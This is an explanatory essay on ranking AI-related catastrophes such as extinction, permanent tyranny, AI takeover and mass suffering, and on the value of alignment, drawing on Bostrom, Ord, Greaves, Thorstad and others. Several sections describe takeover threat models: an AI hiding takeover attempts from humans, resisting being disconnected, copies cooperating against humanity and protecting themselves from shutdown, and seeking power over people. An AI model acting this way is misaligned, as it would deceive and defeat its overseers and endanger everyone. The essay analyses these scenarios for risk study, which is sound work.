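# How bad different AI catastrophes would be, and what successful alignment is worth

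## The outcomes compared, and what makes one worse than another

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews three ways AI could contribute to a global disaster. People might use AI to fight more destructive wars. AI might advance dangerous sciences, such as biotechnology, faster than anyone can govern them. Or developers might lose control of a system that plans better than they do. The possible disasters differ in kind as well as in size. Some would kill a great many people but leave survivors to rebuild, while others would end the species or leave people alive in a world they could never again change.

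Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to rank these outcomes. The ranking matters in practice because funders and governments cannot do everything at once, and work that prevents a terrorist attack may do nothing to prevent a dictatorship. It also affects how highly to value successful alignment.

Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for shaping the world. Alignment means that an AI reliably pursues the aims its makers or users intend. This definition doesn't depend on whose aims they are or how good they are, so a system that faithfully serves a tyrant counts as aligned.

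### Seven outcomes

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent system for an airborne virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola, passes between people before symptoms show and evades known vaccine techniques. If the release partly failed and health services contained the outbreak, but 20 million people still died, that would be a lesser catastrophe, meaning a disaster that kills or harms many people but leaves humanity able to recover.

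A war could be far larger and still belong in the same class. For example, AI systems advising the Russian and US governments could help turn a crisis between them into all-out nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities could dim the sun and cause crops to fail for years. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one modelling team's estimate that such a war could kill over five billion people, but another team expects less soot and milder effects. This example assumes the higher death toll and that the survivors rebuild over some centuries.

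Permanent totalitarian control is rule over the whole world by one person or group that nobody can ever remove. It is a form of lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a version in which a dictatorship takes over with the help of powerful AI. Life becomes grim for nearly everyone, but a resistance forms and people keep hoping to win within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner core knows that the technology has made the regime impossible to overthrow. For simplicity, we can assume that the takeover itself kills few people.

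In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. The result is disempowerment, meaning humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord compared the danger to the position of chimpanzees, a clever species at the mercy of a cleverer one. In a mild case, the AI systems keep people comfortably fed and housed, but use the rest of the world for their own purposes and let humans decide nothing important.

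In a worse case, everyone dies. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the case considered here, this happens too fast for most people to notice. Extinction means that every human dies and leaves no descendants who carry on. The definition includes the second condition because humans could slowly evolve into something else, or give way to successors with lives as good as ours, and neither would obviously be a catastrophe.

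A mass-suffering outcome, often called an s-risk, is a future with so much suffering that it is worse than no future at all. For example, an AI might run trillions of simulated minds that can feel, use them as workers or test subjects, and keep most of them in constant distress. The humans alive today might live on in comfort and never find out.

The alternative to all of these is a good outcome with aligned superintelligence, in which people keep control of their future and have far better means of shaping it. Ord (2020) writes in *The Precipice* that humanity has enough time to end disease, poverty and injustice, on a planet that will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

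### Severity, probability and priority

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. A good deal of disagreement about AI comes from confusing severity with how likely the outcome is, or with how much anyone should do about it now. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom measures a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity together make up severity. He adds that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if our actions can make its probability much larger or smaller. This affects the risk's priority, not its severity.

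An asteroid impact and an engineered disease would be equally severe if they killed everyone, even if one were much more likely than the other. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Ord's figures of about 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth in the coming century, and 1 in 30 for the risk from engineered pathogens over the same period. Other researchers ÓhÉigeartaigh cites think engineered pathogens are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction.

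Expected value joins severity to probability: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. With deaths as the measure, and a world population of about eight billion, two of the outcomes above might compare like this (the probabilities are invented):

- A 10% chance of an attack that kills 20 million: 0.10 × 20 million = 2 million expected deaths.
- A 0.1% chance of extinction: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths.

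Extinction is the rarer event, but it accounts for four times as many expected deaths as the attack, even without counting people not yet born. Preventing the attack could still take priority. If a year's work would halve the chance of the attack but cut the chance of extinction by only a hundredth, work to prevent the attack would avert a million expected deaths, compared with 80,000 for work to prevent extinction.

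### What makes a catastrophe existential

Bostrom's paper sorts risks by scope and intensity, with two grades of intensity, endurable and terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, whereas a terminal harm destroys its victims or permanently and severely reduces their chance of living the kind of life they want.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
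| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The field's central term, "existential risk", comes from the bottom right-hand box. Bostrom first defined it as a risk where the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that many writers blur the distinction between an existential risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe, and the catastrophe itself.

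Later versions changed the grid. According to *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015), Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković had by 2008 described existential risks as "transgenerational" in scope, so one axis now measured both how many people an event affects and how many generations it reaches. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) focused entirely on time, describing existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity.

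The dividing line is permanence, which puts some terrible events on the milder side. Bostrom counts a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, and likewise a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the scheme consigns planetary-scale violence to a lesser category and makes genocide, by definition, less than an existential risk. Bostrom partly answers this by writing that endurable does not mean acceptable, and the grid does mark genocide as terminal for the people who suffer it. Read as a way of sorting events by whether humanity recovers, the grid doesn't rank how much the victims matter. But Bostrom also calls the worst wars and epidemics of history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. That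 remark does rank the harms, and anyone who thinks the victims' standpoint should count for more has a substantive disagreement with him.

An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. Ord divides these catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity gets stuck in. The first kind is extinction. The second is unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilisation; he gave Fitch the example of people reduced forever to foraging in a ruined environment. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". This includes permanent totalitarian control, as well as disempowerment with human survivors if the machines' own projects are worth little. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold for existential catastrophe vague. Most of humanity's potential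 must be gone, but some minor kinds of flourishing, or a remote chance of recovery, may remain.

An existential catastrophe therefore need not kill anyone. Ord's examples include a world that permanently gives up further technological progress, and one in which people willingly let machines that cannot feel replace them, without realising how much less valuable the replacement is. He compares the first to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may still be an enormous loss. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives the example of a regime that uses mass surveillance to rule the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and kills everyone. Although the eruption causes the deaths, most of the damage is done when the regime takes hold.

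An event can therefore kill billions without being existential. A war that killed five billion people would leave about three billion, roughly as many as were alive in 1960. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats. If they rebuilt, the war would be a lesser catastrophe, though still the worst event in human history so far. Greaves counts the same war as existential if advanced civilisation never returns.

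People living through such an event could not be sure whether the loss was permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a world dictatorship from which humanity has a slight chance of escape. The loss might not be permanent, but it would be odd to wait until the end of history to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. If a free future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 5%, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If the chance of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 5 to 0, which counts as a second existential catastrophe under this definition.

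Greaves refines the idea by using extinction as the measuring rod. In her version an event is an existential catastrophe if

expected value lost through the event > α × expected value lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly,

where α is a large fraction; she suggests that 90% or 50% would both be reasonable. Immediate extinction then scores exactly 100%. A mass-suffering outcome scores more than that, because it is worse than having no future. Greaves also prefers to count what an event causes and to leave out what it merely reveals. In her story of the hidden dictatorship, the catastrophe is the takeover. The day the public learns that there is no way out is a dreadful day, but it changes nothing about the regime's permanence.

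### Four yardsticks

All of this leaves open what "value" is. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves give reasons to care about the whole future, but there are other reasonable ways to measure an outcome, and much of the dispute over AI catastrophes is about which one to use.

Comparing outcomes by number of deaths needs the least theory, but it ignores the world the survivors live in, so a bloodless coup followed by endless tyranny scores close to zero.

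A broader measure counts everything that people now alive would lose, including health, freedom and prospects as well as years of life. This is close to the person-affecting view, the moral view that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction does not harm the people it would prevent from being born, because they would never exist to be worse off.

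Measuring a catastrophe by the value lost from the whole future includes the people who would never be born because of it. The simplest theory behind this measure is totalism, which judges a state of affairs by adding up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Because the future could be very long and populous, under totalism the loss of those future lives can far outweigh the deaths of the eight billion people alive now.

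Outcomes can be compared mainly by how much suffering they cause, with little or no weight given to happiness. Greaves notes that views that strongly favour reducing suffering are less likely to imply that early extinction would be bad.

The table ranks the six bad outcomes in the versions described above, with 1 as the worst and an equals sign for a tie.

| Outcome | Deaths | Losses to people now alive | Value lost from the whole future | Suffering caused |
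|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills 20 million | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| War that kills 5 billion, then recovery | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Permanent totalitarian control | 4= | 3 | 3= | 2 |
| Disempowerment, with people comfortable | 4= | 5= | 3= | 5= |
| Sudden extinction | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5= |
| Mass suffering of simulated minds | 4= | 5= | 1 | 1 |

Several of these rankings depend on details that could easily have been different. Extinction ranks low in the last column only because it is quick; a slow extinction by famine would rank above the war. Someone who also counts the suffering that extinction prevents in its favor would rank it last. Whether eight billion people lose less from lifelong oppression than five billion lose from death depends on how cruel the regime is. If the regime made most lives worse than not living at all for long enough, it would be a mass-suffering outcome and would rank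 above extinction in the third column too.

Other details matter less than the choice of measure. Under any plausible assumptions, the 20 million deaths are not a large loss compared with the whole future, and a count of human deaths excludes the simulated minds. People may therefore agree on every fact about these two outcomes and still rank them in opposite orders because they use different measures.

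Agreement seems more likely about permanent tyranny than about human extinction. Some people doubt that extinction would be very bad, because they hold a person-affecting view, give priority to suffering, or think that humans do more harm than good to other species. Greaves expects that even they would probably count a totalitarian takeover made permanent by technology as an existential catastrophe.

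## Why the danger is traced to superhuman capability

An outcome is permanent only if nobody can undo it. A dictatorship that lasts forever has to defeat every rebellion, and AI systems that take power for good have to defeat every attempt to take it back. Most accidents and attacks fall short of this because the survivors can respond. Researchers who worry about existential catastrophe therefore pay most attention to capability, meaning how good a system is at achieving whatever it aims at. Their argument has four steps:

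1. Skill at planning, inventing and persuading gives power over the world.
2. Nothing we know of stops machines from becoming much better at these things than people are.
3. AI systems with enough of this skill could defeat all of humanity combined, if they aimed to.
4. So the worst harm an AI could do grows with its capability, and its aims determine whether it does that harm.

An AI can have an aim in this sense without having desires or feelings. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. If an opponent blocks its plan, Stockfish finds another plan for winning.

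### How machines could come to outmatch humanity

MIRI uses military history to argue that skill leads to power. A 21st-century army would crush an 11th-century one because it has better technology, which people invented by thinking and experimenting. Planning and persuasion are also sources of power. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky summarises Bostrom's picture of an AI with "cognitive superpowers". Such an AI could manipulate people, make a fortune and refrain from any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop.

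The main evidence that machine ability doesn't stop at the human level comes from narrow tasks. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and came to play it far better than any human, without studying human games. MIRI also points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that engineers can add processors to a computer far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain that has to fit through the birth canal. AI systems could also help design their successors, which might speed up progress further.

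Go has fixed rules, and a program can easily practise it endlessly. AlphaGo Zero shows that human ability isn't a natural limit, but not that every skill has so much room for improvement. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, gives examples of skills that have little. No machine can beat the best humans at tic-tac-toe, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Still, Grace guesses that there is a lot of room overall. She expects plenty of it in contests, where what matters is being better than the opponent, and a struggle for power is a contest of this kind.

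MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. In one week, each would do about 190 years of thinking. MIRI concedes that inventions would not arrive at that rate, because physical tests take time. But it expects fast thinkers to find ways to need fewer tests, much as space probe designers do by planning carefully and running simulations.

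Karnofsky thinks AI could be dangerous without superhuman genius. He imagines an AI arriving in about 2036 that can do any job a person could do remotely. Developing it would take far more computing power than running it, so its owner could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, even before the copies earn money to pay for more computers. He thinks that if the copies worked together against humanity, they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

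These numbers depend on one report's estimates of what it would cost to develop and run such a system, but even a tenfold error would leave tens of millions of copies. The assumption that all the copies would cooperate against people matters more. Karnofsky makes it so that he can ask whether an attack could succeed before asking why one would happen. He also considers the objection that people could switch off the computers. He replies that this would make a takeover harder, but that a large population of AI systems would probably find some way to protect itself.

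### The same aim at different levels of capability

The harm an AI could do in pursuing a given aim depends heavily on its capability. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. A much weaker system with the same aim and the same disregard for others might take over the computers of hospitals and power companies to get more processing power, and thousands of people could die before engineers disconnected it. That would be a lesser catastrophe, because the engineers would repair the damage and nobody would build that system again.

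A superintelligence could have the same aim and no more ill will, but the engineers might be unable to disconnect it. Since they could keep it from reaching its answer, it would have a reason to stop them, and it might be capable enough to succeed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) distinguishes systems that seek power from those that don't. A system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but the harm is more easily limited by the power it already has, whereas a capable system that seeks power works to remove that limit.

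A level of reliability that is good enough for a weak system could be reckless for a more capable one, because expected harm depends on how much harm the system can do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has an aim that leads it to do all the harm it can. If it can kill at most 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 100. If it can kill all eight billion, the chance of such an aim would have to fall to one in 80 million to keep expected deaths at 100.

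Greater capability can make the worst outcome more severe, and it may also make a system more likely to attempt a takeover. Grace remarks that control of the universe would, in principle, help her love life, but getting it would be so expensive and difficult that the idea is laughable. An AI with a harmful aim and poor odds of winning might likewise do better by cooperating. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic arguments assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choice becomes much more complicated. MIRI puts little trust in good behaviour during tests partly because a system with no real chance of taking over may behave well whatever its aims are.

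The same capability is why an aligned superintelligence would be worth so much. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) credits human intelligence and technology with raising life expectancy from 30 to 75 over the last 250 years. MIRI's imaginary nation of scientists could do 250 years of thinking in about nine days. Clinical trials would still take time, so cures would arrive more slowly than ideas, but even a small fraction of that speed would transform medicine. A dictator would gain just as great an advantage from a system that faithfully carried out their orders.

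It is less clear that anyone would remain in charge of such a system. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre distinguishes alignment from control, which he thinks requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He compares the humans in charge to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. A year of business would feel like a week, and most decisions would be over before the executive heard about them. Aguirre argues that people could not meaningfully control even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, so it would absorb power instead of granting it to its makers. If he is right, alignment alone doesn't secure the good outcome described earlier, in which people keep control of their future. They would depend on the system's aims staying good and couldn't correct a mistake.

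### Whether intelligence brings power

Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains human success. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can buy drinks from overseas. Bob is more powerful because of what other people invented, and because banks and communications let enormous numbers of people cooperate. A machine somewhat cleverer than a person would therefore be unlikely to out-invent a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them.

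Even within one society, the advantages of intelligence look modest. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty matter as well, and an AI might have none of these.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that human power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to the power of the people who use it. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations.

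They also argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can gain useful knowledge. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Learning which medicines or economic policies work can require experiments on people, and societies are unlikely to let AI developers run as many as they like.

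Karnofsky's argument avoids much of Grace's objection, because several hundred million cooperating copies would be a society. Grace guesses that AI systems would easily beat people at coordinating and at absorbing human knowledge, and she accepts that AI systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations could probably take over the world. But she says the usual argument leaves open the empirical questions of how much thinking AI systems will do and how much of it they will direct to their own ends. She adds that the money AI systems earn would normally go to their owners, and that employers have reason to avoid workers they can't trust. These points count strongly against a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system, but they mostly suggest that a takeover by a large population of much more capable systems would take longer.

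Experience gives some support to the claim that AI is just a tool. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* notes that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its job. But such software has tended to be narrow. Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that a top chess program makes moves nobody can predict but generally does nothing except play chess. He attributes the danger to the combination of intelligence, generality (competence across many kinds of task) and autonomy (acting with little oversight).

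*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that AI could change the world gradually and still be unlike any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about speed is also stronger for ordinary products than for a takeover. Products spread slowly partly because customers, managers and regulators have to agree to them, but a system seeking power would not need most of them to agree. It would still have to wait for physical experiments, as MIRI admits.

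Grace also notes that much the same argument would apply to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and can do things that no individual can. They cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end the world. One could reply that corporations are made up of people, who can refuse orders, resign or go to the police. Grace answers that the argument then needs to include this difference, because intelligence and goals alone are not enough. This seems right, and it makes the worry more specific. An organisation of AI systems becomes more dangerous as it stops needing human staff.

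### Power to do things and power over people

Even if AI systems gain a great deal of power, people don't necessarily lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes "power to", the capacity to do a wide range of things, from "power over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so gain power to do many things, but the patients gain some as well. The usual argument holds that AI systems would seek whatever helps with most goals, such as money and technology. This is "power to", which one party can gain without anyone else losing it.

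Bales suggests two reasons AI systems might seek power over people, which are to use their labour and to stop them interfering. The systems would have to be strong enough to dominate us but weak enough to need our labour or be threatened by our resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it may not exist. Force would also have to work better than trade, which often takes fewer resources and is less risky. More capability therefore does not always mean more danger, because a system far more capable than us might have no reason to control us.

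An AI system might take things people need even if it never gave them orders. A system that gives advice on a single stock trade within the next minute needs few resources, but one that tries to make as much money as possible, forever, always has a use for more. If AI systems with such open-ended aims could seize nearly all resources, people could lose the means to live decent lives. This danger grows steadily with capability and doesn't depend on capability falling within a particular range.

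Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, reply that many kinds of power, including military power, are zero-sum. They also expect people to use their power to disable misaligned systems, which would give those systems an incentive to disempower people first. The second argument works well for systems that humans can still threaten, but for other systems the argument has to rest on competition for resources.

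Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than humans and pursue open-ended aims without limit. He considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative and is himself sceptical that a takeover will happen. People could also lose most of their influence without dying out. In one of his scenarios, humanity keeps the Earth while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy.

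### Keeping the capability and limiting the autonomy

If the danger comes from combining intelligence with generality and autonomy, developers might keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposes "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that would tend to specialise in one field and have real limits on what they can do without people. His main example is medicine, where a Microsoft system solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% at most for human doctors. A system that only diagnoses illness can be superhuman at that task and still have few opportunities to take control.

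MIRI is pessimistic about restrictions like these. An AI buried underground with no network connection would be safe but useless, because people build AI to affect the world. MIRI also argues that long, complicated projects require a system that keeps pursuing its goal when it meets obstacles. The diagnostic program is a useful system that falls between these extremes. Grace thinks that people with good AI tools might do nearly as well as autonomous systems on large, one-off tasks such as advanced science. If so, Suleyman's limits would make AI less useful, but by a smaller amount than MIRI expects.

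Competition may be the harder problem, because a company that limits its own systems does not protect anyone from a rival's unlimited ones. Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how we could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter.

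## The view that extinction is far worse than any lesser catastrophe

An AI system able to kill most of humanity might still leave some people alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked how much worse a disaster of that size would be if it left nobody. He compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

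Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, that war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing everyone would add only 82 million deaths. Parfit himself thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater.

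Parfit's reason was that humanity's future could be very long. The Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people rebuilt, their descendants could still have almost all of that future, whereas extinction would end it. He expected this loss to matter both to utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and to people who care more about science, art and moral progress, which may have hardly begun.

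### Whether most people agree

Psychologists have since tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his comparison to 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants ranked the outcomes and then said which difference was greater. They wanted to prevent human extinction but generally did not think it was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wipes out humanity but allows recovery.

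The researchers then varied the question. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species, when the human catastrophe involved less direct harm, or when the question prompted them to think about long-term consequences. People also found extinction uniquely bad when it meant giving up a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering, and that this is an important reason they disagree with Parfit.

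These results suggest that many people who disagree with Parfit didn't reach their view by considering the long future and deciding that it doesn't matter. The results don't show that he is right, because a prompt about long-term consequences directs attention to what he cares about, and a utopian future makes extinction worse by stipulation. The result about animals is the hardest to explain away, because people seem to care about the survival of a species when the deaths of individual humans don't distract them. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) has since examined how bad people think extinction would be, how likely they think it is, and how much importance they give it.

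### From Parfit to Bostrom and Ord

Parfit's argument did not need an exact figure for the size of the future, but Bostrom (2003) tried to calculate one in *Astronomical Waste*. His calculation covered the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If advanced computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

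Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million, so he reckons that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He tells utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority.

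The calculation assumes that future lives would be worth living, that the value of different lives adds up, and that a life doesn't count for much less because it comes later. Someone with a person-affecting view would reject Bostrom's use of it.

In later work he suggested a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A war that killed 99% of people would count as OK if humanity fully recovered. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, rejects the rule partly because futures that avoid catastrophe could still differ greatly in value.

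Ord's *The Precipice* brought this view to a wider public. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the chance of one from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at only one in ten thousand. He complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing such a catastrophe. If Parfit and Bostrom are right about the stakes and Ord is roughly right about the odds, preventing extinction looks like an overwhelming priority.

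### What a 99% disaster would cost

The argument doesn't depend on people settling other galaxies. If people stay on Earth and 100 million babies are born every year for a million years, there will be 10^14 future lives. Extinction today would prevent all of those lives and kill 8.2 billion people. A disaster that killed 99% of the population would kill 8.1 billion, so the loss from extinction would be about 12,000 times as large.

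That comparison assumes the survivors recover. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance they never do, and that in this case humanity loses the whole future. The expected loss from the disaster is then:

- Deaths in the disaster: 8.1 billion.
- Future lives: 0.01 × 10^14 = 1,000 billion.

The disaster's total expected loss is about a hundredth of the loss from extinction, and more than 99% of it comes from the 1% chance of no recovery. If that chance were 10%, the disaster would be about a tenth as bad as extinction. Counted this way, the chance of recovery matters far more than whether the disaster kills five billion people or eight.

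Nobody knows what that chance is, because no disaster in recorded history has come close to this size. David Thorstad, in a blog post about his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, writes that civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt" after a war that killed 99% of people. There are reasons to agree with him. About 82 million people would survive, roughly as many as lived on Earth three thousand years ago, and they would have books, tools and scrap metal that nobody had then. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, so a society that lost it could probably develop it again. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years, and the population recovered within a couple of centuries.

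The Black Death is weak evidence about a disaster this large, though, because it left most communities with enough people to keep their farms, crafts and institutions going. Industry may also be harder to restart than farming. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, and it used easily reached coal, much of which is now gone. So the case that farming and towns would recover is stronger than the case that an advanced civilisation would, and most of these calculations assume an advanced civilisation.

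The cause of the disaster matters too. An engineered virus would leave buildings and farmland intact, but a nuclear war might ruin harvests for years. If AI systems killed 99% of humanity and stayed in power, the survivors might have no chance to rebuild. That would be an AI takeover with human survivors, and in the long term it could be almost as bad as extinction.

### If the danger never goes away

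The worked example also assumes that humanity is certain to last a million years if it avoids extinction today. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations like this ignore background risk, the risk that something else will later wipe humanity out. Preventing one catastrophe gives people the chance of a long future, but they still have to survive all the later ones.

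Suppose the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year. This is lower than the roughly 0.18% a year we would face if Ord's one in six held for every century. At a 0.1% annual risk, humanity can expect to last only about 1,000 more years, with about 10^11 future births instead of 10^14. Extinction would then be about 13 times as bad as the 99% disaster, instead of 12,000 times.

The table shows how this ratio changes with the risk. Thorstad calculates the expected future lives for the rows with risks of 0.1%, 1% and 20% a century, using a similar scenario with ten billion lives a century for a million years.

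| Lasting risk of extinction | Expected future lives | Extinction compared with deaths in a 99% disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None for a million years | 10^14 | 12,000 times as bad |
| 0.1% a century | 10^13 | 1,200 times |
| 1% a century | 10^12 | 120 times |
| 0.1% a year (9.5% a century) | 10^11 | 13 times |
| 20% a century | 4 × 10^10 | 6 times |

Parfit's ranking holds in every row. Even at six to one, the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. But it is vastly greater only if the danger becomes very small.

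The table also understates the 99% disaster by counting only the people it kills. Eighty-two million survivors would have far fewer children than eight billion people. If births stayed at 1% of the normal number for 200 years, with an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, the disaster would also prevent about 18 billion expected births. Extinction would then be only about four times as bad.

The small chance that survivors never recover also matters less. In the original example, it accounted for almost the whole expected loss. With only 10^11 future lives, a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of one billion lives, much less than the 8.1 billion deaths. Someone who expects a short future therefore has reason to care mainly about the people a disaster kills, even if they accept Parfit's view that future lives count fully.

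A shorter expected future also changes Bostrom's trade-off between speed and safety. If humanity can expect another 1,000 years, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is worth a delay of about ten years, rather than ten million. That could still justify slowing down a dangerous technology, but the benefits of having it sooner would no longer be negligible.

### How much it is worth to reduce the risk

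Thorstad also objects to the way Bostrom describes small reductions in risk. In one example, Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. (With that many future lives, extinction would be about a million times as bad as the 99% disaster. Rendall quotes an estimate of about the same size.)

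For humanity to have even a millionth of a percentage point chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk per century would have to stay below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for the present century is tens of thousands of times higher. People alive today may be able to lower the risk in their own century, but they have much less influence over the risk a million years from now.

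In *High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad, 2023), the argument starts from a simple model that comes from Ord himself. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and each century carries the same extinction risk, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged, doing so is worth *f* × *v*, whatever the risk was to begin with. For example, halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century of human life. The first adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving this century, but survival brings an expected total of only five centuries, including this one. The second adds only one percentage point, but survival brings an expected 50 centuries.

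Ord's high estimate of the risk therefore doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it if the risk stays high forever. A higher lasting risk makes the work less valuable if removing a tenth of a percentage point is equally hard from any starting level, because that reduction is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% per century as when it is 20%.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model that would favour people who want to reduce existential risk:

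- Later centuries might be more valuable because they have more people or better lives. If a century's value grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 present centuries when the risk is 0.2%. When it is 20%, the same cut is worth only 4.5.
- People might be able to lower risk in every future century at once. With a 20% risk, lowering it by a tenth forever is worth only five-ninths of a century.

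These are still large benefits by ordinary standards, since a century of human life includes billions of people. Thorstad disputes the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than any other way of helping people. He accepts for the sake of argument that we should add up everyone's welfare, including that of people not yet born. The disagreement is therefore about what will happen, so someone could accept all of Parfit's ethics and still agree with Thorstad.

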